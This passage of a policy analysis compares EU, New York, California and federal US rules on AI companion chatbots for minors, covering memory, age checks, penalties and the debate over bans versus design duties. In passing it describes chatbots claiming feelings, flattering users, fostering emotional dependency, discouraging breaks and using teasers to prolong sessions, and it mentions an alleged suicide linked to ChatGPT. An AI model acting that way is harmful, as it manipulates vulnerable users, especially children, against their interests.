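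The memory rule is stricter than the EU's in one way, because it adds a time limit. A chatbot may not use personal or health information that comes from an earlier session or is more than twelve hours old. Under the EU proposal, a chatbot could keep using old information within a single endless thread. But the American rule has no exception for safety. If Lena mentioned suicidal thoughts on Tuesday night, the wording would seem to stop the app from using that information on Wednesday night, when that could help keep her safe.

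A company can offer the barred features only after checking that the user is an adult. A user's own statement counts only if they say they are a minor. Companies must offer more than one method of checking, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must normally delete the age data immediately. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version, objected that the bill defined a minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18, yet in effect required the company to check everyone. The signed text keeps both rules, which can work together because an adult whose age hasn't been checked gets the restricted chatbot, as under the EU proposal.

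The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and can ask a court to order companies to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted one violation per child, an app with 1,000 young users in New York could face a penalty of up to $25 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that would be far more than a European fine of 3% or 6% of turnover.

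### California builds on its 2025 law

California's first companion law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition depends on what a product can do, whatever its maker intended. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, conclude that the definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Game characters are exempt only if they keep to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm.

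SB 243 required all companion companies to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Its extra duties for minors were modest. A company that knew a user was under 18 had to disclose that the chatbot was an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

The 2026 law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", keeps the definition and the suicide protocol but replaces the duties for minors. Most of the new duties apply from 1 July 2027. The law requires companies to assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to reduce the risks they find (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

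In California, a minor's companion chatbot must by default have no persistent memory and send no push notifications. Sessions are limited to an hour, and total use of a company's companion chatbots to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The EU proposal is unclear about who can switch memory back on. California's memory rule has exceptions for safety and user preferences, and it lets users aged 16 and 17 continue old chats if the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

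Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, including claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support and discouraging breaks. This list is much more specific than the EU phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies", and a tester could check for most of these behaviours in transcripts. The "reasonable measures" standard is also less strict than New York's ban, because a company that tested and filtered its chatbot properly might not be liable for an occasional lapse.

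In a crisis, the chatbot must refer a child to a suicide hotline or similar service. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Article 14 seems to lack this kind of direct duty.

California also requires the independent checks that the Future of Life Institute wants in Europe. Companies need an outside audit by 2029 and another every two years, but those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption covers Lena's app and probably most dedicated companion apps, but not OpenAI.

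To comply with the age rules, a company can either determine each user's age or give everyone most of the child protections. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. This is convenient and avoids sending a passport to every chatbot company, but it relies on that person entering the correct age. For chatbots on the web, where the signal may not be available, the attorney general's draft rules would accept face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs.

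Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, though emotional harm must amount to serious distress. New York's law does not give children this right to sue.

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but refused to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". California treats social media more strictly. On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed a law barring teenagers from "addictive" social media, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The state therefore distinguished between AI companions and social media much as the Commission did.

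### The federal bill would keep minors out

Senator Josh Hawley and colleagues from both parties introduced S.3062, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee later replaced the whole text, and the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both versions. The new version defines an AI companion by how the chatbot behaves instead of by what its maker designed it to do.

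Under the new definition, an AI companion simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show persistent affection, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or maintain a lasting persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. Lena's character clearly qualifies. ChatGPT might qualify if it responded personally enough to a teenager's confidences.

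Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the holders proved they were adults, and block anyone the check identified as a minor. Parents could not override the block by giving permission. The US Attorney General could sue for up to $250,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could seek court orders to stop violations. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well.

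The bill is not law. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, and LaCasse wrote in late October that the states were acting in the absence of federal action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. One competing Senate bill, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June, relies on safety by design, parental settings and independent audits instead of a ban.

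### The four texts compared

| | EU proposal | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 | Federal S.3062 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Separate definitions of AI companions and general chatbots | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language | Human-like AI that can meet social needs | Chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets a further test |
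| General assistants covered? | Yes | Very likely | Some, probably | Only if they behave like companions |
| Access for minors | Yes; a parent must enable it for under-13s | Yes, without the barred features | Yes; parents can block under-16s | No |
| Simulated emotion | Barred if likely to create emotional dependency | Barred | Companies must take reasonable measures against it | Can make a chatbot a companion, and so off limits |
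| Memory | Off by default, except for safety | No personal or health information from earlier sessions or over 12 hours old | Off unless a parent changes it, with exceptions | No specific rule |
| Age checks | Users count as minors until a check shows otherwise | Required before offering barred features | Check ages or protect everyone | Required for every companion account |
| Enforcer and penalty | AI Office and national AI authorities; maximum unconfirmed | State attorney general; $25,000 per violation | Public prosecutors; $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child; private lawsuits | US Attorney General; $250,000 per violation |

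### A bot that says it missed the user

Suppose Lena opens her app on Monday after a weekend away, and her character writes, "I missed you."

Under the EU proposal, this sentence alone would probably not be enough for a case, because the dependency Roeingh describes builds up over many messages. An authority would have to show that the character's messages, taken together, were likely to make children dependent.

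In New York, a screenshot of the sentence might be enough to show a violation. The sentence suggests that the chatbot has human emotions and implies a personal relationship, and the law bars both regardless of their effect on Lena. Hochul promised at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends. Commissioner Virkkunen made a very similar promise about "human friends", Euractiv reported, but New York's text comes much closer to fulfilling it than the EU proposal does.

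New York's rule is easier to enforce, and it doesn't rely on evidence about dependency in children, which researchers have hardly measured. But it covers much more than companionship. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real or fictional human, so a history app apparently could not let a 15-year-old interview a chatbot playing Cleopatra. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins.

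In California, the sentence comes close to a claim that the chatbot can feel emotion. A prosecutor would ask how often the character says such things and what the company did to prevent them. If the character added that Lena should visit more often, that would also conflict with the rule against suggesting that a child needs to return frequently.

Under the federal bill, Lena should not be using the app at all, but an adult who had passed the age check could still hear the sentence every day. If ChatGPT kept expressing affection for teenagers, the bill could require OpenAI to exclude them or make the assistant more reserved. For a general assistant, the ban would therefore work much like a design rule.

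The teaser that kept adults talking longest in the farewell experiment might not be covered by Article 14, and it fits none of New York's twelve features well. California's rule against discouraging breaks is the best match.

### Are these social media rules in disguise?

The main objection to such laws comes from Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other tragedies show a need for effective rules, but argues that legislators are copying weak remedies from social media, such as age checks for everyone and outright bans, which cut children off from useful tools without dealing with the actual risks. Ambrose also opposes time limits and objects to scapegoating sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter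 and agree.

The argument is strongest against the federal bill, which would take companions away from children who benefit from them as well as from those who are harmed. California's time limits and notification rules also clearly resemble social media regulation, but restrictions on memory or on claims to have feelings have no real equivalent on Instagram. These restrictions address features particular to companions, and the four-week trials with adults give some reason to think that a warm manner matters.

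The concern about useful tools is partly justified in New York too. The Business Council warned that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew their products. The signed law doesn't ban tutoring bots, but a bot that calls itself "your tutor" might count as claiming a professional relationship, and one that says a pupil's second draft is better might count as giving an opinion. With $25,000 at stake for each violation, a cautious company could decide that serving young users isn't worth the risk. Clearer wording would solve much of this problem while keeping the rules on emotional manipulation.

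Supporters of design duties reply that children can keep the tool while companies remove the harmful behaviour. Newsom gave essentially this reason for rejecting a ban and asking for another bill. In Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), Curtis argues that parents deserve confidence that chatbots aren't fostering unhealthy emotional dependence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state assembly, pointed to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. The allegation is unproven, but it concerns a general assistant, so it also supports covering more than dedicated companion apps.

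Ambrose and the supporters of design duties agree on parental controls and rules for conversations about suicide, both of which California has adopted. They disagree mainly about what should happen when nobody has told the company how old a user is. Ambrose wants parents to be able to set a "child flag" on a device, and apps would have to check for it before showing age-restricted material. This would spare adults from age checks, but a child whose parents never set the flag would look like an adult to the apps.

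That is a serious weakness for companions, since parents tend to underestimate how much their children use AI, as Galissaire reported. Protection by default reaches children whose parents haven't noticed the app, but it causes adults some inconvenience. That inconvenience seems reasonable for a limit on memory or simulated affection, but it is harder to justify when the default is a complete ban.
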